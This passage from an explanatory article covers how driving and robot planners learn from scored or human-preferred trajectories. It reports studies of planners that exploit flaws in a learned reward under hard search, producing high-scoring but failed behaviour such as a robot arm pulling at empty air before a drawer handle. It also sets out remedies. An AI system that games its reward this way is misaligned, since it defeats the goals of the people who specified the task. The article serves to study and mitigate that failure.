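Recordings also include drivers' faults. The maximum-entropy formula can treat an occasional lapse as chance, but if most drivers follow too closely or exceed the speed limit, the best-fitting reward favours doing so. Employing skilled drivers helps, but passengers may not want to be driven that way. In the simulator studies, many people preferred a more defensive style than their own. Choices between drives can correct for this, since people can reject driving they would do themselves. They can also judge a crash without anyone having to have one.

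### Who scores the alternatives

A recording shows only one way to drive through a scene and gives the planner no information about the others. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) adds scored alternatives. For each scene, the software creates thousands of variants by changing the path and speed of the human trajectory, then simulates each one against the recorded traffic and scores it. The planner learns to produce several of the best variants. A separate scorer learns from both good and bad ones and picks the plan to execute.

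The scores are PDM Scores, so no person judged any of the alternatives. Of the candidates, 49% got the full 100 points and 34% got none. The software kept up to 32 good and clearly different candidates per scene, about 2.6 million in all. In 55% of the scenes where it found any such candidates, at least one outscored the human driver.

Where the human scored below 95, almost all the missing points were for progress, which means that the winning alternatives mostly went further in the same four seconds. A passenger may or may not want that, so the 55% should not be read as the share of scenes in which the human could have driven better. The PDM Score ignores the permitted direction of travel, so Rao and colleagues accepted only alternatives that follow it.

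Their planner scored 95.1 points with the benchmark's own training data and 95.6 with additional synthetic scenes, slightly above the human average of 94.8. They trained each model once and reported the version that scored best on the test scenes, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The closed-loop results are more persuasive. Over 345 simulated episodes, the planner trained on the benchmark's data scored 44.0 on a measure of route completion and driving quality, against 39.4 for the best rival with similar data. Its refinement stage helped on average but made the hardest episodes worse. In a version without that stage, extra training data reduced the consistency between successive plans from 70.6 to 32.3 in one test.

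Waymo's Rater Feedback Score and DriveJudge get closer to people's judgement, though a fixed scale guides Waymo's raters and GPT-4 helped label the pairs for DriveJudge. So when a team says its planner learned from preferences or scored trajectories, the first thing to find out is who or what did the scoring. If a formula did, the planner inherits the formula's faults, and training on more alternatives reinforces them.

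### Searching hard against a learned reward

In November, *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested whether a reward learned from real human choices is safe to maximise if it is also accurate on choices not used to train it. The tests used simulated walkers and robot arms, not cars. The planner works like the driving planner of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues. At each step, it averages 256 random variations on its plan, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

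The planner starts from the plan of a policy that imitates recorded behaviour and tries variations on it. A number called the temperature controls how strongly the planner favours higher-scoring plans. At a temperature of 3, a plan that scores one point more gets 1.4 times the weight, while at 0.01 the best-scoring plan gets practically all of it. Bakshi and Bose mostly used the simulator itself to predict the outcomes of plans, so any failure had to come from the learned reward or the search.

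The table gives the true return, which the planner never saw.

| What controls the robot | Two-legged runner, crowd's labels | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy alone | 412 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 480 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
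| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

With the true reward, harder search raised the return in all four columns. With a learned reward, it cut the return well below what the robot achieved without search. The worst drop, 76% (from 898 to 216), occurred with a reward learned from a person's labels. The arm failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, while the imitation policy opened it every time.

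Testing the learned rewards on held-out choices did not reveal the problem. The rewards predicted between 75% and 97% of those choices, and the one behind the worst failure scored 97%. In the labels for that reward, the person's stated preferences matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, but the person could not tell the two clips apart in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the pairs the person had decided, it never did, even with those pairs in the correct order.

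A planner compares plans that differ only slightly, so its reward must rank close calls correctly, and people find those the hardest to judge. The choices held out for testing are mostly easier. In a drawer-opening task with a robot arm, a reward learned from 500 labels got 88% of the held-out choices right, but its scores for the planner's own variations had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. In some runs, the arm moved into a corner that the reward rated highly but the training data had never covered. In others, it pulled at the air about 10 centimetres in front of the handle.

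Some simple mathematics explains why harder search is riskier. Bakshi and Bose show that the true gain from search can fall short of the predicted gain by at most

spread of the reward's errors × √(N/k − 1)

when the planner averages the best k of N plans. Suppose the errors are half as large as the spread of the scores themselves. The best of 256 plans typically scores about 2.8 spreads above average, but the possible shortfall is 0.5 × √255 ≈ 8, so the planner could end up 5.2 spreads worse off. If it averages the best 64, the predicted gain is only about 1.3, but the shortfall is at most 0.5 × √3 ≈ 0.9 and some gain is certain. This is a worst case, and the errors need not line up so badly. On a window-opening task, harder search helped with every number of labels.

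Their safest remedy tests the reward on the planner's own variations and uses the result to set how strongly the planner searches. A person ranks 100 pairs of variations, and c is the share of pairs that the reward orders the same way. The reward's correlation with the truth is then estimated as sin(π(c − ½)). If c is 50%, the estimate is 0 and the planner does not search. If c is 75%, the estimate is 0.71 and it searches moderately. On the drawer and plate tasks, this rule succeeded in every run and kept 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's return, which is far better than 24% but still less than the robot got without searching.

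The rankings in that test came from the true return, which a real robot does not have. When the person who labelled the training pairs also ranked the 100 test pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the reward and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 when the other person ranked them. A learned reward should therefore be checked by someone who did not label its training pairs, though correcting for the many pairs called ties also solved the problem here.

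Another remedy averages five separately trained rewards and subtracts a penalty where they disagree. It raised the drawer result from 504 to 801 but did not improve the plate result, because rewards trained on the same labels tend to share their mistakes. Increasing the number of labels to 2,000 made hard search safe for the drawer, but it remained harmful for the plate.

Choosing better pairs to label worked best. Bakshi and Bose used half of the 500 drawer labels on runs that the planner had produced with an earlier version of the reward. Hard search then scored 834, and 975 with the penalty for disagreement, which beat the imitation policy and matched the penalty's result with 2,000 ordinary labels. Reward repair applies the same principle when people are asked about the behaviour that the current reward produces. For a car, this would mean showing people the turns and merges that the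 planner now favours, including the strange ones, as well as clips of ordinary traffic.

It is uncertain how far the failure carries over to cars. The learned rewards were small networks, only two people supplied the human labels for the arm, and most results are averages over 10 or 20 runs. Driving planners also often choose among fewer and more sensible candidates. The planner by Rao and colleagues has 64, and its first stage shows a milder form of the problem. The best of the 64 plans would score 99.8 on average, but the plan its learned scorer picks averages 94.8 and scores zero in almost 2% of scenes. In a test of the second stage, better training targets raised the best available plan's score by 2.8 points but the chosen plan's by only 1.5. The planner still gained from better candidates, but Rao and colleagues did not test the same scorer with thousands to choose from.
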